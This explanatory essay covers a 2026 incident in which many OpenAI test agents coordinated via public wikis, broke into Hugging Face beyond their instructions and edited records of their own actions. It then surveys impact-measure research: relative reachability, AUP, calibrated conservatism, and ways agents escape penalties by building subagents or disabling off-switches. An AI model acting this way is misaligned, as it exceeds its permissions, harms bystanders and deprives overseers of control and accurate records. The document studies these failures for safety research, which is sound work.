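The site's moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June and took them for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours. The agents noticed and created backup pages. The effect on this bystander came from the volume of posts on an open site, so a count of the computers the agents broke into would not include it. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considers attempted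 hacking, though OpenAI disagrees.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company called the agents' behaviour misalignment, meaning that the system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one and says the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report on the wiki, but not when it was sent.

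Researchers soon found more sites that the agents had reached. Reuters reported at least ten, and *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12. They included wikis about puzzle games and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Volunteers were still finding others on 10 September, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

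It isn't clear what the agents on these sites were supposed to do. Ars Technica thought the wiki agents were probably taking a test of hacking ability. The researchers who found them told Reuters that OpenAI had more likely given them difficult research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. If the researchers are right, agents will improvise message boards even when nobody has asked them to hack.

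### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The May training runs and the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July were out of scope, so OpenAI is the main source for both. The investigators also didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The discovery of the wiki soon afterwards showed that the question of a wider pattern was important.

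The investigators started with about 285 agent transcripts selected by OpenAI, which covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search. The combined set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. Some agents had tampered with small parts of the records of their own actions, and the investigators can't rule out changes they didn't notice.

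Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and expect that they missed others. They didn't catch it lying, but they doubt that they would have noticed. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's labels. The numbers of messages and files are more reliable because they come from a copy of the message board.

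OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR accepted no payment, though OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

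David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. His comparison is too harsh for the central events, since the investigators had most of the messages and transcripts, but it is a fairer criticism of what OpenAI left out of scope. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI's report doesn't include the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

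### What the intrusion shows

OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its technical report, published the same day, describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to combine. The "outlier" description is less convincing because OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and chosen a test whose creators warned that some tasks might be impossible. Agents had also been leaving one another messages on the package service and the German wiki since May.

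Ajeya Cotra's personal view goes much further than OpenAI's. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts with the AI company itself. In late August she expected that, within about six months, the most advanced agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside the company that made them.

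The scale of the cooperation and the agents' willingness to work for the group support Cotra's concern. But nobody knows how to measure "half of the way", the agents mostly wanted to pass a test, and their attack faded once the coordinators' runs ended. They also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra agrees, but this doesn't reassure her much, because agents that did try to hide might not leave such a clear warning.

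Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the agent had done what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat. "It's not gone rogue," he told Stokel-Walker. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own.

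Woodward was right about the cheating, but he spoke on 22 July, when the public knew of only one agent, not of hundreds working together. It is hard to argue that the agents simply did as OpenAI asked, because their instructions limited them to one weakness and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Some had also stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. The choice of word matters little for Hugging Face, which had to deal with the same intrusion either way.

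Others put more of the blame on OpenAI. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that it had neither isolated nor monitored the agents well. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of Abundant Security, said that such tests had been normal for years but the models had become more capable. Both can be right, since a test environment that was adequate for weaker models may not hold stronger ones.

Marcus Hutchins, who had registered WannaCry's web address in 2017, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement about the intrusion was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI models can gain from describing them as formidable. But Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and Wijk and colleagues examined the messages themselves, so his criticism applies more to OpenAI's tone than to the basic facts.

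Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the intrusion the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. His claim holds only if worms don't count as agents. OpenAI makes a narrower claim, that this is the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents acted as a group in that they shared what they found and could continue one another's work, which the copies of the Morris worm could not do.

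## Impact measures: penalising an agent for what it changes

The scorer in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only for the right flag, so breaking into Hugging Face did not lower an agent's score. A designer could penalise breaking into companies, but would then have to anticipate every other harm too. Some researchers have tried to write a single general penalty instead. An *impact measure* is a formula that scores how much an agent changes the world, and the designer subtracts that score from the agent's reward.

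Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and took place in tiny simulated worlds. They matter mainly because they showed how a reasonable-looking penalty can go wrong. A method from 2026 applies the idea of penalising an agent for what it changes to agents driven by language models.

### The shared formula

Nearly all the proposals have this form:

penalised reward = task reward − weight × deviation from a baseline

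*Reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent learns to maximise the total. A *state* is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as the position of every object in a room. The baseline is what the designer compares the actual state with, and the deviation is a number that measures how far apart the two are. The weight sets how much task reward a given deviation cancels.

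Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a vase and an omelette to explain the weight on the penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent crossing a room can save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible. With a suitable weight, the penalty is larger than the gain from the shortcut but smaller than the reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette whatever its reward.

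Some measures also use *Q-values*. For a given goal, the Q-value of an action is the best total reward the agent can get after taking it. If a delivery robot could earn at most 10 points after turning left but only 4 after driving into a ditch, the Q-values of those actions are 10 and 4. Researchers usually give later rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent penalised for departing from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour *interference*.

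Inaction from the start avoids that problem because it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never done anything, in which case the customer would still have eaten the sushi. However, this baseline creates another bad incentive, called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

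In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a revised version of their paper. This penalises the agent once for moving the vase. After that, the comparison starts with the vase already safe, so returning it to the belt would count as a new change. A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects, so both groups also simulate a period of inaction after each option.

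### Comparing a world with and without the AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider far more powerful systems. A sufficiently powerful AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Their penalty compares the world where the AI turns on with the world where it stays off. This comparison only makes sense if the AI has some chance of staying off, so they suggest sending the start signal through a medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

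A world with the AI on and a world with it off will always differ at the level of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is in each world, and the penalty is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination. The facts only have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI could hardly seize power without disturbing some of them, and nobody has to measure them all.

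Using probabilities also avoids penalising the AI for pure chance. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. The result matters a great deal, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so the penalty stays small.

Getting useful work out of such an AI is harder. If people notice that it has done anything, the news alone could change economic policy or the future of AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's message to its users out of the comparison. This blocks the AI's other routes to influence but leaves the message as dangerous as before. They also suggest splitting a task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one would supply the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each would work as if the other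 were switched off, and so would predict little effect from its own output, because the laser would miss without both coordinates. The scheme fails if the two AIs can observe each other.

All of this is theory, without any experiments. It also relies on the AI's own estimates, and Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an AI able to modify itself might change how it makes those estimates.

### Relative reachability

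Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that a program could calculate, so they used *reachability*, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls a little with every step needed, and is 0 if the agent can't get there at all. If each step multiplies it by 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

An obvious penalty is one minus the reachability of the baseline state. But any irreversible act brings this to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* averages the loss over all states:

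deviation = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. The "max" means that losses count and gains don't. Imagine a world with five states, all fully reachable from the baseline. An action that cuts off one of them scores 0.2, and an action that cuts off four scores 0.8.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures on small grids, with 20 runs for each. A score of 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the bad behaviour that the grid was built to reveal. In a third grid, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it would stay stuck. These are the results for relative reachability, in the version where distant states count for less:

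| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Keep the box out of the corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two of the tests, a penalty with the wrong baseline was much worse than no penalty. The good results are also close to the best these penalties could achieve, because for each case the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest score. That score measured what the designer really wanted, and a designer outside a laboratory doesn't have such a score.

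The exact calculation also does not scale much beyond small grids, because it covers every pair of states. A world with only 1,000 states has about a million pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures impact by goals instead of states. Smashing a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, and spilling paint does the same to every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The extra goals are called *auxiliary* because the agent measures its ability to achieve them but doesn't try to.

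In the version given by Naiff and Goel, the penalty for taking action a in state s is:

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)| ÷ Σ |Q_i(s, no action)|

Q_i is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i. The numerator adds up the changes in what the agent could achieve, and dividing by the denominator turns the total into a proportion.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. One action leaves them worth 9 and 10. The total change is 1, and dividing by 20 gives a penalty of 0.05. A drastic action leaves them worth 2 and 18, for a total change of 16 and a penalty of 0.8. If the weight is 1 and either action earns a task reward of 0.5, the mild action is worth 0.45 and the drastic one −0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should take the mild action and avoid the drastic one.

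Half of the drastic action's penalty comes from making one goal easier to achieve. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be 0.4 and the action would be worth taking.

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining ability as well as losing it, because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that people have turned off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also obstruct changes people would welcome.

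#### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back. The researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, so these held no information about crates or people.

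An ordinary learning agent failed three of the tests, those with the crate, the person and the off-switch. AUP passed all five. Changing one design choice at a time showed which parts mattered:

- When only losses counted, the agent disabled its off-switch.
- With inaction from the start as the baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.
- With the starting state as the baseline, it disabled the off-switch and also stopped the pallet.

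The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without that model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. But it needed only five random goals to handle the crate safely. This supports the idea that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, at least in worlds this small.

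The tests also showed an upper limit on the weight. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. Every auxiliary goal was then worth nothing, so the penalty for finishing was 1 before weighting. The agent's net reward for finishing was therefore 1 minus the weight, and it never finished when the weight was above 1.

### SafeLife

An agent has few ways to do damage in a grid with one crate. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which a live cell on a grid survives only if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life only if it has exactly three. Disturbing one cell can therefore destroy a pattern some distance away.

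The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns do not affect its reward, but the test measures how much the agent disturbs them by comparing them with how they would have developed if it had never acted. Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents trained only for reward did their tasks well but caused a lot of damage.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many for the methods used on the small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal. The researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number and based the auxiliary goal's reward on that number. The network learned from 100,000 views collected by moving at random, with nothing to mark green cells as important. The agent spent the next million steps learning the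 Q-values for this goal and then trained on the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

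In three of these four tasks, the agent performed no worse when it avoided side effects, although Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding them must hurt performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may, by chance, have guided the agent's learning in a useful direction.

The AUP agent compares less favourably with one the researchers trained using a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting condition. The agent with the simpler penalty disturbed fewer green cells when removing red cells and when building among many green ones, although it earned less reward. It failed only when new cells appeared at random, where it usually earned no reward.

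The results also varied with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the main test. All the main results come from levels the agents had trained on. The agent's behaviour was also still sensitive to the weight. The default was 0.1, a weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further eventually made the agent stop moving.

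### Calibrated conservatism

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) adapts AUP to agents driven by language models. Nobody can calculate the best total reward obtainable after an edit to a large program, so the paper replaces the Q-values with scores from *overseers*, which can be weaker AI models or any other programs that give an action a number. The main agent rates several possible actions, including a cautious default. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default.

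They also replaced the fixed weight with one that changes after every action:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise. The target is the violation rate the user will accept. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean actions therefore cancel out one violation, which matches the target rate of one violation in twenty actions.

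Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most:

target + ((safe weight − starting weight) ÷ step size + 1) ÷ n

The safe weight is the level above which the agent always chooses the default. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but the guaranteed limit only comes close to the target after many actions. With a target of 5 per cent, a safe weight of 1, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the limit is 16 per cent over the first 100 actions and 6.1 per cent over the first 1,000.

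The proof assumes that the default never causes a violation and that somebody finds out whether each action caused one. Bounded delays in finding out only lengthen the early period. The overseers can be poor judges, as long as their scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the default.

#### Sabotaged code and text adventures

The main test used 300 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, one each with a large, medium and small budget of steps. The small-budget patch was the default. About half the time, the agent had a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the large-budget patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

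| Target rate | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Without them, picking the large-budget patch at random 9 per cent of the time and the small-budget one otherwise would, on average, solve about 13.5 per cent of the tasks, and 5 per cent of the chosen patches would contain a planted flaw. With the overseers, the method solved 14.3 per cent of the tasks, or two or three more out of 300.

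Unlike random picking, the adjustable weight doesn't require knowing the sabotage rate beforehand. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, the method let through 6.1 per cent after the jump, while a system based on majority votes let through 18.2 per cent.

Overman and Bayati also used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. In ten runs of one game, an agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward 49.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the agent earned slightly more than the unpenalised one, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

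### Criticisms and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds problems with the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty weight.

#### Doing nothing can be dangerous

If an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that, on a winding road, an agent compared against doing nothing would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without knowing the task. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the default in their coding test, and all four kept violations within about one percentage point of the 10 per cent target. That is encouraging for coding, where a small, harmless patch is usually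 available, but a car in traffic may have no equally safe choice.

Lindner and colleagues also argue that offsetting is sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks over a vase. If each action is compared with doing nothing at that step, the agent is penalised for the risk to the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. One reply is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore side effects, and would give it a reason to resist shutdown. They prefer to use a map of causes and effects to protect the results of the task while letting the agent reverse the steps it took along the way.

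As a simpler compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest allowing offsetting only over short periods. Closing a door a minute after opening it is harmless, but reversing a change from years ago could hurt people who have come to rely on it. This seems workable, although somebody still has to decide how long the period should be.

#### Size is not the same as harm

Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI running a chemical plant, if penalised for the total mass of its waste, might choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight won't help, because the measure treats the two kinds of waste alike. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect which changes matter, but this requires much of the work that impact measures were supposed to avoid.

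Naiff and Goel reply that judging impact should still be easier than judging value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Designers can also err on the side of calling too many things impactful, with some loss of usefulness but little loss of safety. But Naiff and Goel also describe a case that supports the critics, in which an AI's actions tilt the planets' orbits very slightly. Measured by the mass displaced over a billion years, this could be a far larger change than killing every human. Any usable measure must therefore reflect, at least roughly, what people care about.

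Chaotic surroundings cause a related problem. If every small movement eventually alters the weather, every action looks drastic and the agent does best by staying still. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Four years later, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put this into practice.

#### Finding the weight

The natural approach is to start with a very high penalty weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought in 2019 that this could reduce the risk of releasing an agent that wasn't cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein were more worried, because a designer might lower the weight a million times with no result and then, on the next step, skip past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues agree that the useful range of weights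 may be very narrow.

Overman and Bayati's method avoids this guesswork, but it learns from violations that have already happened. That is acceptable for frequent, repairable errors, such as a flawed patch that somebody catches later. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, where the first violation may itself be the catastrophe.

Even a well-chosen weight only works if the penalty is calculated accurately. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent which computes the penalty from its own model of the world has an incentive to change that model until its actions seem harmless. It might also create another agent whose actions the formula doesn't count. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a person for guidance when the score is high. The measure would then only have to detect that something unusual was about to happen, but a person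 would have to answer before the agent went ahead.

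## How impact measures would have handled the worms and the intrusion

A worm mainly creates further agents, so a penalty that excludes those agents' actions would exclude most of the harm. No published experiment seems to have applied an impact measure to a worm or to an attack by many agents at once, so any conclusion about the historical cases is an inference from properties that researchers have derived theoretically or observed in small tests.

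An impact measure restrains an agent that chooses its actions by their expected reward. The old worms followed fixed instructions, so for them we have to assume that a worm's author calculated the score before release, and ask whether the author would have seen the danger from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did choose their actions, so a penalty could have applied to them directly.

### Effects that arrive late

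A step-by-step baseline misses delayed harm unless the formula also simulates what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it breaks. The first copy of a worm poses a similar problem because it changes very little when it arrives.

A simulation can reveal only the effects that occur within the period it covers. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a fixed number of steps ahead, so their method misses anything that happens later. An early version of Stuxnet would have crashed infected computers 20 days after installation, and a shorter simulation would have missed the crashes.

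Krakovna and colleagues count all later steps but give each one slightly less weight than the one before, so the penalty depends on how fast the worm grows. Suppose a step lasts one minute and each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the previous one. Code Red grew by about 1.9 per cent a minute, faster than the weights shrink, so the penalty would be large. Stuxnet took about five weeks to double. An infection just one day after its release would count for less than a millionth of an immediate one, and the penalty for reaching 100,000 computers would be close to zero. Longer steps would change the penalty, so how a slow worm is scored depends on a technical setting that has nothing to do with harm.

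In simulating the future, the formula also makes the odd assumption that the agent does nothing after the action it is considering. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and can't count on preparing for its landing. Similarly, an agent that planned to remove its copies afterwards would be penalized as if it never would. For worms this is the safer assumption, because a recall often fails. Stuxnet's makers, for example, could not easily reach copies on closed networks.

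Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the penalty after somebody reports a violation, rather than simulating the future. Its guarantee weakens as the longest possible reporting delay grows. With a target of 5 per cent, a safe weight of 1, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the guaranteed limit on violations over 10,000 actions is about 5.1 per cent if reports are immediate. If reports can take 1,000 actions to arrive, the limit is about 15 per cent, and there is no guarantee over the first 1,000 actions. Stuxnet circulated for at least a year before anyone outside the operation reported it.

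### Agents that build or recruit other agents

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal for low-impact AI, showed in 2020 how an agent could escape some penalties by building a *subagent*, a second agent that works towards the same goal. In *Appendix*, the earlier of two blog posts on the problem, a robot earns its reward by pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would give it the ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove, and never gains the ability to teleport.

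Armstrong then gives the robot materials for building another one. Building the second robot doesn't change how quickly the first could reach the red button, so it adds no penalty. The first robot then stops moving for good, and a step-by-step baseline gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. It is now very powerful, but the formula measures only what the first robot can do.

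The later post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, generalises the result. If a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future options. In the extreme case, the original agent is boxed inside a new robot that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise.

Some impact measures are more vulnerable to subagents than others. Naiff and Goel conclude from Armstrong's work that a subagent can get around a penalty for gaining abilities but not a penalty for losing them. A measure that compares facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, is also safer, because it counts a change no matter who caused it. That safety depends on the baseline, though. With step-by-step comparisons, an agent that builds a helper and then stops acting incurs no penalty for what the helper does later, unless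 the future simulated when it built the helper already included those effects. Researchers adopted this baseline to stop agents from undoing their own good work, but it is the easiest one for a subagent to defeat.

The trick works only if the first agent gives up control of the helper, because if it could still give orders, the helper's abilities would count as the first agent's. A penalty on gaining abilities would therefore probably favour worm copies that nobody can recall over copies that obey an order to stop, even though victims would want copies that can be stopped.

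Turner, replying to the *Appendix* post, called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement" and promised partial solutions. Another reader compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their child breaks a vase. The answer depends on the child's age and much else, and the reader doubted that any short formula could capture such judgements. Turner answered that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. The SafeLife results support the claim about scaling, but SafeLife agents can't build other agents.

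Penalising the creation of subagents would require a definition of a subagent. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong suspects that a general definition is impossible to find. He adds that the penalty for building a subagent would also have to exceed the penalties the agent would incur without one.

The definition would be easy for Code Red, since every copy was the same program. It is harder for AI agents that install a different model from the one they run on, as several did in the 2026 replication tests. Recruitment is harder still to cover because, as Naiff and Goel point out, an agent could persuade a human to do its work instead of building anything. At Hugging Face, the agents persuaded one another, and OpenAI had started all of them.

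### Predicting effects on an unfamiliar network

An impact measure can penalize an agent only for effects that the agent predicts. Naiff and Goel stress that a real agent would use its own imperfect model of the world to calculate both the baseline and the deviation from it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem for the baseline by giving their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

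Their agent had to learn which states it could reach from which others, and it treated one state as unreachable from another until it found a route through its own experience. On a grid with a few dozen squares, the agent soon finds the routes. On the internet, an agent using the same method would assign no loss to cutting off a hospital it had never come across, because it had never counted the hospital's systems as reachable. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems also interrupted remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. An agent that knew about the modems but not the turbines would have counted only part of the damage.

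Better prediction makes the problem of chaotic surroundings worse, because the agent sees more of the consequences of every small movement. Lindner and colleagues still don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because avoiding side effects depends on it. They want the measure to separate serious effects from trivial ones, which means the designer again has to decide which effects matter.

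The score can also change as the agent learns. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their faith and no longer thinks that private blasphemy matters. An agent might first represent a server as an address and later as something a clinic relies on. An action it had already taken could then turn out to be far more serious than its original score implied.

### Many agents at once

An inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For most of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, that is probably nearly the same as what did happen, because once the attack was under way, the others would have carried on if any one of the later arrivals had done nothing.

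Suppose the attack did 10 units of harm. If the harm were divided equally, each agent's share would be about 0.014, well below a limit of, say, 0.05 per agent, although the total is 200 times that limit. If the formula instead penalized each agent for the difference its absence would have made, most agents would receive almost no penalty, and the penalties would add up to far less than 10. The penalties can also add up to more than the harm. If an attack needs both of two agents to succeed, each is penalized for all 10 units, and the total is 20.

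The formulas compare one agent's actions with that agent's inaction, and none divides an effect among several agents. Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme for aiming a laser with two AIs relies on this. Two agents that each held half of what they needed to break into a company would also score close to zero if each measured its impact as if the other were switched off.

Using the starting state as the baseline would make the other agents' actions count toward the score again. At Hugging Face, this might have given an agent a reason to oppose the attack, since the attack changed the company's systems. But ordinary users also change those systems all day by uploading models and data, so the agent would have had a reason to stop them too, as in the sushi example.

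### Scoring the worms

The Morris worm is the clearest case of a penalty failing because the forecast is wrong. If Morris had expected one repeat attempt per machine, he would have predicted a seventh of an extra copy on each, given his one-in-seven rule. Judging by the University of Chicago log, the actual number was about 32, or 225 times as many. A penalty calculated from his expectations would have been too small by a similar factor, and he would probably still have released the worm.

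Some measures would have given the Morris worm a low score even with a perfect forecast. The version of relative reachability that ignores how long recovery takes penalises only irreversible changes. The worm did no lasting damage to files, and administrators could restart the machines. The version that counts delays would penalise the lost time, though perhaps only slightly if each machine recovered within a day or two.

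Welchia patched strangers' computers, and a measure of change would count those patches whether or not the owners benefited. Lindner and colleagues see this as a defect. In one of their examples, an AI running a chemical plant discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the penalty on change discourages the AI from using it. The penalty looks more sensible for Welchia. Naiff and Goel suggest that agents should avoid actions with a high impact and a small or uncertain benefit, such as restraining someone who might commit a crime. Restarting thousands of computers without knowing what they are being used for is another such action.

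But a penalty might not have stopped Welchia, because the reward would probably grow with the spread. Suppose each patched machine earned 1 point and incurred a penalty of 0.6. The worm would gain a net 0.4 points from each machine, so spreading further would always raise its score. Only congestion could change this, if the formula included it, because extra traffic does more harm on a network that is already full.

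Stuxnet's makers would have had to set the impact penalty's weight low enough to allow the destruction of centrifuges, and that weight would probably have allowed the spread as well. Suppose wrecking the centrifuges counts as 100 units of impact and an idle infection as 0.001. Infecting 40,000 bystanders then adds only 40, so a reward of 200 still exceeds the total of 140. The score would also leave out the hours that owners spent cleaning up, unless the model predicted how people respond to finding a worm that has done nothing yet.

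That low score for bystanders may be right, because the known harm to them was small. But a score based on effects would give Stuxnet's makers little reason to restrict its spread, and whoever released the program would be relying entirely on the payload's conditions to prevent harm to bystanders.

The mathematics of impact measures hardly matters for WannaCry and NotPetya, because somebody who wants the harm will set the penalty's weight to zero. WannaCry's creators wanted to encrypt as many computers as possible, and NotPetya's at least wanted to damage Ukrainian ones. NotPetya's makers may not have wanted the damage abroad, so a penalty on it might have interested them, but they would have needed to know how far the networks of Ukrainian businesses extended.

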